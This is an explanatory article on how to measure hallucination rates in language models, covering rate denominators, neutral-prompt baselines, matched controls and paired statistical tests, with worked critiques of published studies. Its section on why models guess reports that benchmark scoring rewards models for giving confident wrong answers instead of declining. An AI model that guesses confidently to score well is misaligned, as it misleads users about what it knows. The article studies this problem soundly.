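# Negative controls and reproducibility checks when measuring hallucination rates in language models

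## What a hallucination rate measures and what can distort it

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Sometimes it produces false or unsupported statements, such as an invented court case, a wrong date of birth, or a call to a software function that does not exist, that read as fluently as the rest of its text. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. A hallucination rate is the share of a model's answers or claims that are false or unsupported. Developers use these rates to compare models, and researchers also use them to test whether some feature of a prompt (the text a user gives the model), such as a leading question or a demand for detail, makes hallucinations more likely.

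Claims about prompts need particular care because a high hallucination rate under one prompt can have causes unrelated to the prompt's wording, including how the rate is defined.

### False statements and unsupported statements

Researchers apply two standards when they label a statement hallucinated. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* separates factual hallucinations, which conflict with information about the real world, from "faithful" hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions or from a text the user has supplied. A statement can meet one standard and fail the other. If the supplied text misdates a treaty, a summary that repeats the wrong date is false but supported by the text. Silently correcting the date would make the summary true but unsupported. HKU Business School also counts omitted requirements and formatting errors as faithful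 hallucinations, so a prompt with ten instructions gives a model more ways to fail than a prompt with one, even if the model's factual accuracy is the same.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) objects that checking answers against a supplied text partly measures how well a model follows instructions. Its benchmark (a standard set of test questions) instead requires the model to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge looks up the source and marks the claim as hallucinated if the source does not exist as cited or does not fully support what the model attributed to it. On research questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, working without web search, got the reference wrong in 38.6% of claims and the content wrong in 83.9%. A study that counted only bad references would therefore have reported less than half the hallucination rate from the same text.

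### The denominator

Take ten questions. A model answers five correctly, answers two wrongly and declines to answer three. The five correct answers contain four claims each, all true. The two wrong answers contain five claims each, and three of those ten claims are false. The same ten answers then give three rates:

- per claim, 3 false out of 30, or 10%;
- per question, 2 wrong out of 10, or 20%;
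- per question not answered correctly, 2 wrong out of 5, or 40%.

The choice of denominator matters most when comparing prompts. Suppose a new prompt leads the model to correctly answer two of the three questions it had declined. It still gives two wrong answers, so the rate per question stays at 20%. But the number of questions without a correct answer falls from five to three, so the rate among them rises from 40% to 67%. A prompt that asks for longer answers can lower the rate per claim without removing any false statements. If it adds 30 true claims, for example, that rate falls from 10% to 5%.

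Leaving out the correct answers may look like an odd choice, but a prominent test does exactly that. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from a company that compares models, defines its rate as

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The hallucination rate is meant to measure what a model does when it lacks the right answer. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at high reasoning effort both answered 39% of questions correctly, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%.

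The scores on version 1.1 of the test also need careful reading. Google's Gemini 4 Argon (High) has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon (High) at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum setting has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, with nothing for partial answers, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. Those same wrong answers would give it a hallucination rate of about 69%, because the rate is a share of only the 32% of questions it failed to get right.

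Journalists do confuse the denominators. DeepLearning.AI's article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business* described the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but in the same passage gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Correct and incorrect answers cannot add up to 142% of the total. The model's net score of 13 implies that it answered about 41% of all questions incorrectly. That is 89% of the 46% it did not answer correctly, which matches the published rate up to rounding.

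### Why models guess instead of declining

Refusals greatly affect hallucination rates, and most tests give a model no reason to refuse. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) explains how scoring rewards guessing. Under plain accuracy scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing scores better on average only when p exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 point and 75% for a penalty of 3. Of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

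Their results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, illustrate the incentive. The last two rows of the table are calculated by dividing values from the first three.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong (as a share of all questions) | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 56.5% | 78.9% |
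| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 24.8% | 96.7% |

o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. The gap in error rates is much smaller when only attempted questions are counted, because GPT-5-mini was wrong more often than right when it did answer.

Kalai and colleagues then added an instruction to each question, stating that only correct answers earn credit and that the model should make its best guess. GPT-5-mini's non-answers fell from 63.2% to 1.5% and its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, while its accuracy rose by less than six points. This very large prompt effect is real, but it comes mainly from the model answering more often. A researcher testing an emotional or misleading prompt that also discouraged refusals could see a similar jump in wrong answers and attribute it to the emotional or misleading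 content.

The paper also argues that some hallucination arises during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In a simplified mathematical setting, the model's hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays. Later training can lower this rate.

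It is less certain how much leaderboards are to blame for the hallucinations that remain. Kalai and colleagues showed that accuracy scores penalise a remedy that works. They had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of questions (by subtraction from their published scores), but it also cut accuracy from 49% to 42%. It is plausible that developers have passed over such remedies for that reason, but this is inferred from their incentives. Artificial Analysis (2025) made much the same argument about incentives for penalising wrong answers when it launched AA-Omniscience.

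### One prompt, many outputs

The remedy of asking twice works because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. At each step the model computes a score z for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer ends. The temperature, T, is a setting that controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. The lower it is, the more the probability concentrates on the most likely token. At temperature zero, by convention, the program always takes the most likely token.

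Suppose a question asks what year a minor painter died. At temperature 1, the model gives 50% to 1912, 30% to 1913 and 20% to 1921, treating each year as one token. At temperature 0.5 the shares become about 66%, 24% and 11%, and at temperature 2 they become about 42%, 32% and 26%. If the painter died in 1913, the model is wrong 70% of the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0, because it then always answers 1912. If the painter died in 1912, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduces the error rate from 50% to zero.

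A generation is one output from one call to the model, and a repeated run is a further generation from the same prompt and settings. Each item (one question or task in the test set) has its own probability h of a hallucinated answer, and the rate per question for a prompt is the average of h over the items. A single generation per item gives one draw from each item's distribution.

Temperature made almost no difference to the average rates in HalluHard. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1, and GLM-4.7-thinking, an open-weight model, stayed between 77.1% and 77.5% across three settings. The painter example suggests one reason, which is that lowering the temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more often, whether that answer is right or wrong, and these changes can cancel across many items. Rates within single subjects varied more. GLM-4.7-thinking's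 rate on legal questions fell from 67.7% to 64.6% and then rose to 69.4% as the temperature increased.

Confidence intervals and p-values are two standard ways to express how much of a change in a measured hallucination rate could be due to chance. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference.

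### How far the test conditions move a rate

HalluHard has 950 starting questions, with 250 on legal cases, 250 on research, 250 on medical guidelines and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far, so every conversation has three turns. To limit cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the starting questions in each of the three text subjects and checked up to five claims per answer. In programming they used all 200 and judged each response as a whole, counting it as hallucinated if it contained at least one non-existent package, import or function call. The headline average therefore combines three per-claim rates with one per-response rate.

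On the same starting questions, Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate averaged 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. Nearly all of the fall came from research questions (84.0% to 29.6%) and medical guidelines (85.6% to 29.2%). The rate fell less on legal questions, from 44.8% to 33.0%, and rose on programming questions, from 25.7% to 29.0%.

The higher hallucination rate in programming with web search is only weak evidence that search made the answers worse. With 600 responses in each condition, the usual formula for a 95% interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives roughly 22% to 29% without search and 25% to 33% with it. The p-value for the difference is about 0.20, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five if search had no effect. This calculation is rough because it treats the three responses in a conversation as independent. The drops of more than 50 percentage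 points in research and medicine are far too large to be explained by sampling variation.

The rate also varies with reasoning effort and over the course of a conversation. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of its legal claims with reasoning switched off, and in 28.8%, 33.5% and 25.7% at low, medium and high effort. Rates rose in later turns of the legal, research and medical conversations. On research questions, each model repeated between roughly 4% and 20% of its incorrect first-turn references in later turns. Rates fell in later turns of the programming conversations, perhaps because the follow-up questions grew narrower. The simulated user responds to what each model has written, so two models get the same opening question but different follow-ups.

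Every question in HalluHard also includes an instruction to cite sources inline, so even the 60% measured for Opus 4.5 without web search is not its hallucination rate in ordinary use. Changing the questions can change the scores too. When Artificial Analysis removed the easiest, saturated items from AA-Omniscience for version 1.1, most models' net scores fell although the models had not changed.

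### Four explanations for a high rate

Suppose a researcher writes a prompt containing a false premise, collects 30 generations and finds invented claims in 12 of them. This 40% rate could have several explanations, each calling for a different check. The prompt may have caused the inventions. The model may invent claims at this rate on these questions however they are phrased; 40% would be unremarkable on a test as hard as HalluHard. The scorer (the person, program or model that labels the outputs) may have marked correct statements as false. Or the rate may be partly due to chance, and another 30 generations might have included only six with invented claims.

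| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The wording of the prompt | Change only that wording and see whether the rate changes with it |
| The model's ordinary behaviour | Measure a baseline on the same items with neutral prompts, which ask for the task without the wording under study |
| Scoring error | Give the scorer text already known to be correct and count the false alarms |
| Chance | Repeat the runs, and compare two sets of generations from an identical prompt |

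More than one explanation can be true at once. A model might invent things in 25% of answers under any prompt, a lenient or harsh scorer might shift the measured rate by a few points, and adding a false premise to the prompt might raise it by ten more. A baseline alone would not show whether those ten points came from the premise being false or from the prompt being longer.

### Negative and positive controls

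Experimental scientists deal with this by adding conditions whose outcome they can predict. A negative control is a condition in which the effect should not appear if the claimed cause is the real one. *Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) argues for using them in epidemiology, where researchers often observe patients without assigning treatments at random. In one of its examples, older people vaccinated against influenza died less often during the influenza season than those who were not. Researchers also found an apparent benefit in the months before the season, which the vaccine could not have caused because there was hardly any influenza to prevent. Healthier people had probably been more likely to get vaccinated, and that difference must also have produced some of the apparent benefit during the season.

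A negative control for the false-premise prompt might be a prompt of the same length and layout with a true premise in the same place. If the hallucination rate rises just as much with the control, the falsehood of the premise does not cause the increase.

A positive control is a condition in which the effect is known to occur, and it guards against missing a real effect. If a researcher finds no difference between two prompts, the prompts may be equivalent, or the experiment may be too small or too badly scored to detect a difference. Switching off web search for Opus 4.5 on HalluHard's research questions would be a good positive control, because it is expected to change the hallucination rate by more than 50 points. An experiment that doesn't detect that change can't be relied on to rule out a smaller one.

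Questions about things that do not exist are less reliable than questions about obscure real things, though more tempting to use. Fan and colleagues used the same templates to write matched questions about artworks and papers, some fabricated and some real but obscure. Models declined many of the questions about fabricated items and guessed more often on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real but little-known painting leaves enough trace in the training data to prompt an answer, but too little for the model to get it right.

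## Building a neutral-prompt baseline

No baseline prompt is neutral in every respect. Chat models accept a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. Hallucination rates can differ greatly depending on whether the researcher leaves it empty, writes "You are a helpful assistant" or asks for a short answer.

### How much the choice of neutral prompt matters

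In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four small open-weight models 3,000 questions about made-up people, companies, landmarks and other subjects, such as who the CEO of the non-existent Dalete Systems is. In this test set, SyntHal, the right response is to decline, so any specific answer counts as a hallucination. The main system prompt looks harmless: "You are a helpful assistant. Answer with a single short phrase." Lu and colleagues then repeated the test with no system prompt, and again with one that told the model to reply "I don't know" unless it knew the answer.

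| Hallucination rate | Short phrase | No system prompt | "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |

If a flattering prompt made Qwen hallucinate on 50% of these questions, its rate would be 23 points higher than with the empty system prompt but 37 points lower than with the short-phrase prompt. The ranking of the models also depends on the baseline, since Qwen had the highest rate with the short-phrase prompt and Gemma had the highest without it.

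The paper's main claim held up better than the hallucination rates did. Lu and colleagues found that models hallucinated more on some types of question than others, and that they could predict these differences from a measure of how simply a model represents each type internally, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. Without a system prompt, the correlations for Gemma, Mistral and Qwen were still between 0.66 and 0.80, so the request for a short phrase cannot fully explain the pattern. Llama hallucinated too rarely without a system prompt to show any pattern, as did nearly all the models when they were allowed to say "I don't know". A baseline close to 0% or 100% is therefore little use for studying patterns.

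When the researcher supplies no system prompt, some models' chat templates, which convert a conversation into the text the model receives, insert a default instruction. It is therefore worth saving the exact text that reaches the model.

### Using several neutral wordings

Since no single wording is the correct baseline, a careful experiment uses several:

1. Before seeing any results, write at least five prompts that request the same task and that a sceptical colleague would accept as neutral. Keep length limits and permission to decline the same as in the prompt under study.
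2. Run every wording, and the prompt under study, on the same items with the same model version, settings and scorer. Mix the runs together so that a change in the provider's service affects all of them.
3. Report the rate for each wording as well as the average.
4. Run at least one wording twice and compare the two sets of answers.

Suppose five neutral wordings give hallucination rates of 22%, 23.5%, 24%, 25.5% and 27% on 200 questions, and an emotional prompt gives 29%. The emotional prompt's rate is 7 points above the lowest neutral rate and 2 points above the highest. A study that used only one of these wordings as its baseline could have reported either difference.

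One way to use all five is to estimate where the rate for another neutral wording would probably fall. With k wordings, a mean rate m and a standard deviation s, the 95% range is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k),

where t comes from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Here m is 24.4%, s is 1.9 points and t is 2.78, so the range runs from 18.6% to 30.2%. The emotional prompt's 29% is inside it, which means that another harmless rewording could plausibly have done the same. Ten wordings with the same mean and standard deviation would narrow the range to between 19.9% and 28.9%, and 29% would be just outside.

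The number of items also matters, because rewording a prompt can help on one question and hurt on another. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 multiple-choice science questions, asking each one 100 times per prompt, and measured accuracy, not hallucination. On one question, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 61 percentage points between "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question". On another, it differed by 63 points in the opposite direction.

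These are the most extreme of the 198 questions, so their gaps are probably somewhat exaggerated. But if the runs are independent, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 26 points on even one question is less than 5%. The wording therefore seems to matter on individual questions.

Across all the questions, the effect nearly vanished. The share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in at least 51 of 100 runs differed by 4 points between the two wordings, with a p-value of 0.065. The share it answered correctly every time was the same for both. GPT-4o mini showed a clearer difference at the 51-run threshold, 6.6 points with a p-value of 0.006, but in the opposite direction from GPT-4o.

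Researchers who test only a few questions can easily mistake these question-level effects for a general one. If a wording has no effect on average but its effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, the measured average will typically be off by about 5 points with 10 randomly chosen questions and about 1 point with 198. Repeating the same 10 questions hundreds of times does not reduce the 5-point error.

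The standard prompt in this experiment again shows how hard it is to write a neutral prompt. It included a system prompt describing the model as "a very intelligent assistant" and an instruction on how to format the answer. Meincke and colleagues found no noticeable change in average performance when they removed the system prompt. Removing the formatting instruction cut the share of questions answered correctly in all 100 runs by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 points for GPT-4o mini, but made no detectable difference to the share answered correctly in at least 51 runs. The instruction apparently made the models more consistent without changing which questions they usually got right.

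### Comparing a prompt with itself

A same-against-same comparison treats two sets of generations from the same prompt as if they came from different prompts, to measure how much the sets differ by chance.

This step is still necessary when the temperature is set to zero. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, explain that computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the hardware, the software and the other requests in the same batch. A tiny difference can change which token the model picks, and therefore the rest of the answer. They cite work by Yuan and colleagues in which the accuracy of reasoning models shifted by up to 9% after changes that, in theory, should have had no effect.

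The useful quantity is the number of items that flip, meaning the model hallucinates on them in one set but not the other. If f out of N items flip between identical prompts, the difference between the two hallucination rates has a standard deviation of about √f / N. With 20 flips among 200 questions, that is 2.2 percentage points, so the difference will fall within about 4.4 points in 95% of comparisons between identical prompts.

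This also helps to interpret the spread among neutral wordings. In the earlier example, 20 flips would mean that chance differences between runs account for about two-thirds of the variance between the five rates. More items or more runs would reduce chance's contribution.

### Paired answers and McNemar's test

When a model answers every item under both prompts, the researcher can compare the results item by item. McNemar's test (1947) does this for outcomes with two possible values. The counts in the table come from an invented example in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), applied here to 20 questions and two prompts.

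| | Prompt B: correct | Prompt B: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt A: correct** | 7 | 1 |
| **Prompt A: hallucinated** | 8 | 4 |

The model hallucinated on 12 questions under prompt A (60%) and 5 under prompt B (25%). On 11 questions the outcome was the same under both prompts, so these give no indication of which is better. Of the other nine, eight favoured B and one favoured A. If the prompts were equivalent, each of the nine would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1, in either direction, is

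p = 2 × (9 + 1) / 2⁹ = 20/512 ≈ 0.039.

Many programs use an approximation instead. If the model does better with one prompt on b items and with the other on c items, they calculate (b − c)² / (b + c) and compare it with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Here that gives 49/9, or 5.4, and a p-value of 0.020, about half the exact value. The exact version is safer when few items differ, but the choice can matter for large tests too. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of two models 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions, where the approximation gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054. Those p-values are too close to justify opposite conclusions.

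Pairing helps because some questions are hard under any prompt. Comparing results question by question removes this variation, which an unpaired analysis counts as noise. Kübler and colleagues calculate that if a model is right about half the time and 10% of its answers flip between right and wrong, ignoring the pairing makes the uncertainty about 2.2 times too large. In one of their tests, accuracy fell by 0.79 points after some of the model's intermediate values were stored less precisely. A paired test gave a p-value of about 0.00002 for this drop, but the unpaired error bars were too wide to reveal it.

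The same calculation can show how many questions an experiment needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number is roughly

N = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²,

where d is the share of items with different outcomes under the two prompts. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 620 questions if d is 20% and about 1,250 if it is 40%. Across 40 comparisons between models, Kotawala found that the paired calculation required a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than the usual unpaired one. The saving might be larger for two prompts given to the same model, since the same gaps in its knowledge affect both sets of answers.

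### A worked case: 124 and 101 hallucinations out of 450

Chen and Wang (2025), in *Valuable Hallucinations*, compared two prompts on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model. The baseline prompt was "Please answer the following question". The other followed ReAct, a prompting method that combines reasoning with actions, and told the model to describe its thinking, state its confidence, cite relevant information and stay consistent with the facts. The model hallucinated in 124 of 450 answers with the baseline prompt and 101 of 450 with the ReAct prompt.

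The rate fell from 27.6% to 22.4%, or 5.1 points. Treating the two sets as unpaired gives a 95% interval for the drop of about −0.5 to 10.8 points and a p-value of about 0.08, so chance is a reasonable explanation.

But the answers are almost certainly paired. The questions came from HalluQA, a Chinese-language benchmark that Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models*. It contains 175 misleading questions, 69 harder misleading ones and 206 knowledge questions. These add up to 450, so the totals fit one answer per question under each prompt. Cheng and colleagues kept most of these questions because existing models had failed them in at least three of five attempts, so neither rate indicates how often Qwen2.5 hallucinates on ordinary questions.

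Chen and Wang report no paired test, but their figures are enough to roughly reconstruct one. They break down the questions that went from an ordinary hallucination to a correct answer by topic and category, and every percentage is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests there were 40 such questions. Up to eight others, which the paper classes as "valuable" hallucinations, may also have become correct. On these estimates, 40 to 48 questions improved under the ReAct prompt, and 17 to 25 must have got worse to leave a net improvement of 23. McNemar's exact test then gives a p-value between about 0.003 and 0.01.

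Eighty improved questions would also fit the percentages, but only if every underlying count were even. The p-value would then be between about 0.06 and 0.08. On the more likely reading, the evidence for a real difference is considerably stronger than the unpaired interval suggests.

The cause of the difference is less clear. The ReAct prompt added several instructions at once, and separating their effects requires controls that change one instruction at a time. Refusal scoring could also contribute. HalluQA's rules count a refusal as a hallucination unless the question is unanswerable, so if Chen and Wang followed those rules, the prompt could have lowered the rate just by making the model refuse less often.

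Their claim about which questions improved is weaker. They conclude that the new prompt greatly reduced hallucinations on misleading questions, which made up 47.5% of those that improved. That would be 19 questions out of 40. Misleading questions are 39% of the benchmark, so about 16 would be expected if improvement were unrelated to category. Some of the 40 might also have improved on a second run of the plain prompt, and comparing two runs of that prompt would have shown how many.

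The paper's other main result concerns "valuable" hallucinations, which Chen and Wang define as statements that are untrue now but could become true. With the ReAct prompt, these rose from 6.45% of all hallucinations (8 of 124) to 7.92% (8 of 101), but only because the total fell. Valuable hallucinations made up 1.8% of all 450 answers under both prompts.

### Reading a null result against a baseline

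A baseline can also keep a researcher from seeing an effect where there may be none. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse the data behind 180 published studies. In one condition they added an instruction to act as a supportive analyst who expected the claim to hold up, and in another, a sceptical analyst who doubted it. The neutral condition had neither instruction. The model analysed each study five times per condition, and they took its majority conclusion as the result.

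Holtdirk and colleagues found no clear evidence that the prompt's framing mattered. The model reached the original study's conclusion in 82% of cases under the supportive prompt, 80% under the neutral prompt and 77% under the sceptical one. Its estimate came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect size in 24% of studies under the supportive and neutral prompts and 28% under the sceptical prompt. Without the other two prompts for comparison, the 82% agreement under the supportive prompt might have looked like sycophancy.

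That is a fair reading, but it doesn't show that framing has no effect. The gap between the supportive and sceptical prompts is about eight of the 169 studies with usable results. Whether that gap is statistically significant depends on how many studies had different outcomes under the two prompts, which the percentages alone don't show. If only ten studies differed, split 9 to 1, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.02. If 30 differed, split 19 to 11, the p-value would be 0.20.

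Holtdirk and colleagues ran paired tests when they varied how much of the original paper the model received. The estimate was within 0.05 of the original in 24% of studies with the full paper, 24% without its methods section and 22% with only the abstract. Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to three or more conditions, gave a p-value of 0.67. The same test would suit a comparison of several neutral wordings.

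The framings were also mild. Both told the model to remain fair, and a blunter instruction might have had more influence. All three conditions used the same reporting form, which listed "same conclusion as original study" as the first option. If that wording encouraged agreement, it could have raised all three percentages without affecting the gaps between them.

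## Matched controls that change one thing at a time

A neutral baseline can show that a prompt raises the hallucination rate, but rarely why, because an unusual prompt, such as the ReAct prompt that Chen and Wang tested, differs from a plain one in several ways. A matched control is a copy of the studied prompt with only the suspected cause removed.

Suppose a neutral prompt gives a hallucination rate of 20%, an angry prompt gives 32%, and a calm prompt with the same length and layout as the angry one gives 29%. The rise over the baseline then splits into two parts:

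studied − baseline = (studied − control) + (control − baseline)

12 points = 3 points + 9 points

Of the 12-point rise, 3 points come from the anger and the other 9 come from something the two longer prompts share. A researcher who used only the baseline as a control would have attributed all 12 points to the anger.

Different controls exclude different explanations.

| Matched control | What stays the same | Explanation it can rule out |
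|---|---|---|
| The same topics without the suspect combination | Subject matter, task, length | The model hallucinates about these topics anyway |
| Filler or random words of equal length | Amount and position of the added text | Any added text would have the same effect |
| A true-premise twin for each false-premise question | Subject and form of the question | The model disputes every premise, or finds the subject hard |
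| A real-entity twin for each invented entity | Form of the question | The model refuses every question of this kind |

Changing only one thing in a sentence is difficult. Replacing a rude word with a polite one also changes how common the word is and how naturally it fits. Before running the experiment, it helps to show both versions of the prompt to someone outside the project and ask them to list every difference. Any unintended difference they list could explain the result.

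### Random words and polite words

An insult at the end of a question might cause errors because it is hostile, or because any stray word there is distracting. In *Toxic HallucinAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added single words to questions about school science, arithmetic and academic subjects. The toxic words ranged from mild ("silly") to insulting ("moron") to strongly profane. For comparison, they added polite words ("please", "kindly") and random ones ("banana", "giraffe"). The baseline was the question with nothing added. The models ran at temperature zero and could output only one token. The study measured accuracy, not hallucination.

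The first version of the paper covered five models, and its abstract said that toxic words "consistently reduce factual accuracy". But all five models were less accurate with random words added than with the most toxic ones. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, for example, answered 65.5% of the unaltered questions correctly, 61.7% with strong profanity added and 60.7% with a random word added.

A revised version, retitled *Prompt PerturbAItions*, tested seven models, and random words lowered accuracy more than mildly toxic ones in six of them. The table gives the revised results for five of the seven. The changes are relative to each model's baseline accuracy, so a fall from 50% to 45% correct would appear as −10%.

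| Change in accuracy | Polite word | Random word | Highly toxic word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −2.2% | −6.9% | −4.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | +1.5% | −22.3% | −20.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | −18.6% | −35.7% | −36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −4.5% | −25.0% | −15.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | −14.2% | −12.6% | −8.9% |

The conclusion here depends on the choice of control. Highly toxic words did more harm than polite words in four of these five models, but they did more harm than random words only in Gemma, and by less than half a percentage point.

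Neither control is a perfect match. Unlike "banana", "please" fits naturally at the end of a question. One of the random words was "quantum", which could change what a science question appears to be about. For a closer match, a researcher could pair each toxic word with a neutral one to which the model assigns the same probability in that position. That requires access to the model's probabilities, which open-weight models provide.

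Shimgekar and colleagues still conclude that toxicity adds a risk beyond general disruption, because accuracy fell steadily from mild to strong toxicity in four of the seven models. This is some evidence for their view, although strong profanity is probably also more unexpected than "silly" at the end of an exam question. Their significance tests compare each group of words with the unaltered question, but comparing toxic words directly with random ones would have tested the claim better. On these figures, it is safer to conclude that a stray word of any kind easily disrupts most of these models.

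The paper rules out refusals as the cause, since the models refused fewer than 2.2% of questions. It acknowledges that the results may not carry over to longer answers.

The random words also help interpret what happened inside the models. On the school science questions, the internal features that varied most with the added word became 163% more active on average after highly toxic words, 155% more active after random words, and 108% more active after polite ones. The similar increase after random words suggests that the features were not responding mainly to hostility.

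### The tarot prompt and its control

Sato (2025), in *Triggering Hallucinations in LLMs*, argues that language models hallucinate when a prompt forces incompatible ideas together. In his main prompt, the user hopes to create a "scientific prediction method" that fuses the periodic table with tarot, and asks where to start on the theory. In the control, the user expresses interest in both subjects and asks the model to "analyze their similarities and differences from a theoretical point of view". Sato matched the prompts for length, at 30 and 29 tokens, and wrote each in two sentences. Every trial began in a new chat.

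A third prompt, also 29 tokens long, combines two distant but compatible subjects. It is a question about which technical factors most affect the products when aperiodic tilings (patterns that cover a surface without repeating regularly) are "integrated with traditional crafts".

OpenAI's o3 then scored each response from 0 (entirely factual) to 10 (pure hallucination or speculation). Each average below comes from 15 scores of only three separate responses for the fusion prompt, or 10 scores of only two for the other prompts.

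| Mean score | Fusion prompt | Comparison prompt (control) | Crafts prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.5 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| o3 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek | 7.7 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.2 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

The fusion prompt scored higher than the control in every model, by 0.7 to 5.2 points. Sato concludes that fusing the concepts is necessary to promote hallucination. The crafts prompt scored lower than the control in every model except o3, where it scored slightly higher. Sato takes this to mean that a logical combination of distant ideas doesn't cause hallucination and may even make a model's output more coherent.

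This conclusion is doubtful because the fusion prompt and its control require different kinds of work. A model can compare the periodic table with tarot by reporting established facts, such as how chemists order the elements and how many cards a deck contains. There are no established facts about a scientific prediction method that combines them, so a model that complies with the request has to invent something. That difference alone should raise speculation scores.

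The sample responses fit this explanation. GPT-4o suggested matching hydrogen with the Fool and carbon with the Magician. When o3 gave that response 7 out of 10, it noted that the response misstated no chemical facts and objected to the unsupported links. (Whether speculation like this should count as hallucination depends on the scorer.)

Unlike the control, the fusion prompt also presupposes that tarot can contribute to a scientific method. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest average on the fusion prompt, and its response described a scientific version as problematic and offered help with building a symbolic system instead. Sato calls this possibly the ideal response. Gemini's result suggests that the false premise could matter more than the fusion.

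The crafts prompt changes the topics, the task and the soundness of the premise together, so it can't isolate the effect of any one of them. It does show that joining two distant subjects in one prompt isn't enough to produce a high score.

A better-matched control would keep both topics, the request for an invention and the doubtful premise about tarot, and remove only the fusion:

> I want to develop separate scientific prediction methods from the periodic table of elements and from tarot divination. Where should I start building the theoretical frameworks?

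This control prompt has 26 words, the same as Sato's fusion prompt. If it scored just as high, the fusion could not be the cause of the high score.

A fourth prompt would allow an experimenter to measure the effect of the task as well. It could say that the user is interested in the idea of fusing the two subjects and ask for a theoretical analysis of that idea. Together with Sato's two tarot prompts and the new control, this gives every combination of fusion and task. The scores here are invented:

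| | Asks for a new method | Asks for an analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Fuses the topics | 8 | 4 |
| Keeps the topics separate | 7 | 3 |

The average effect of the task is [(8 − 4) + (7 − 3)] / 2 = 4 points, and the average effect of fusion is [(8 − 7) + (4 − 3)] / 2 = 1 point. Sato's comparison, from 8 to 3, changes both the task and fusion, so using it to measure fusion would attribute all 5 points to fusion. The difference would still be 5 points if fusion accounted for four of them and the task for one.

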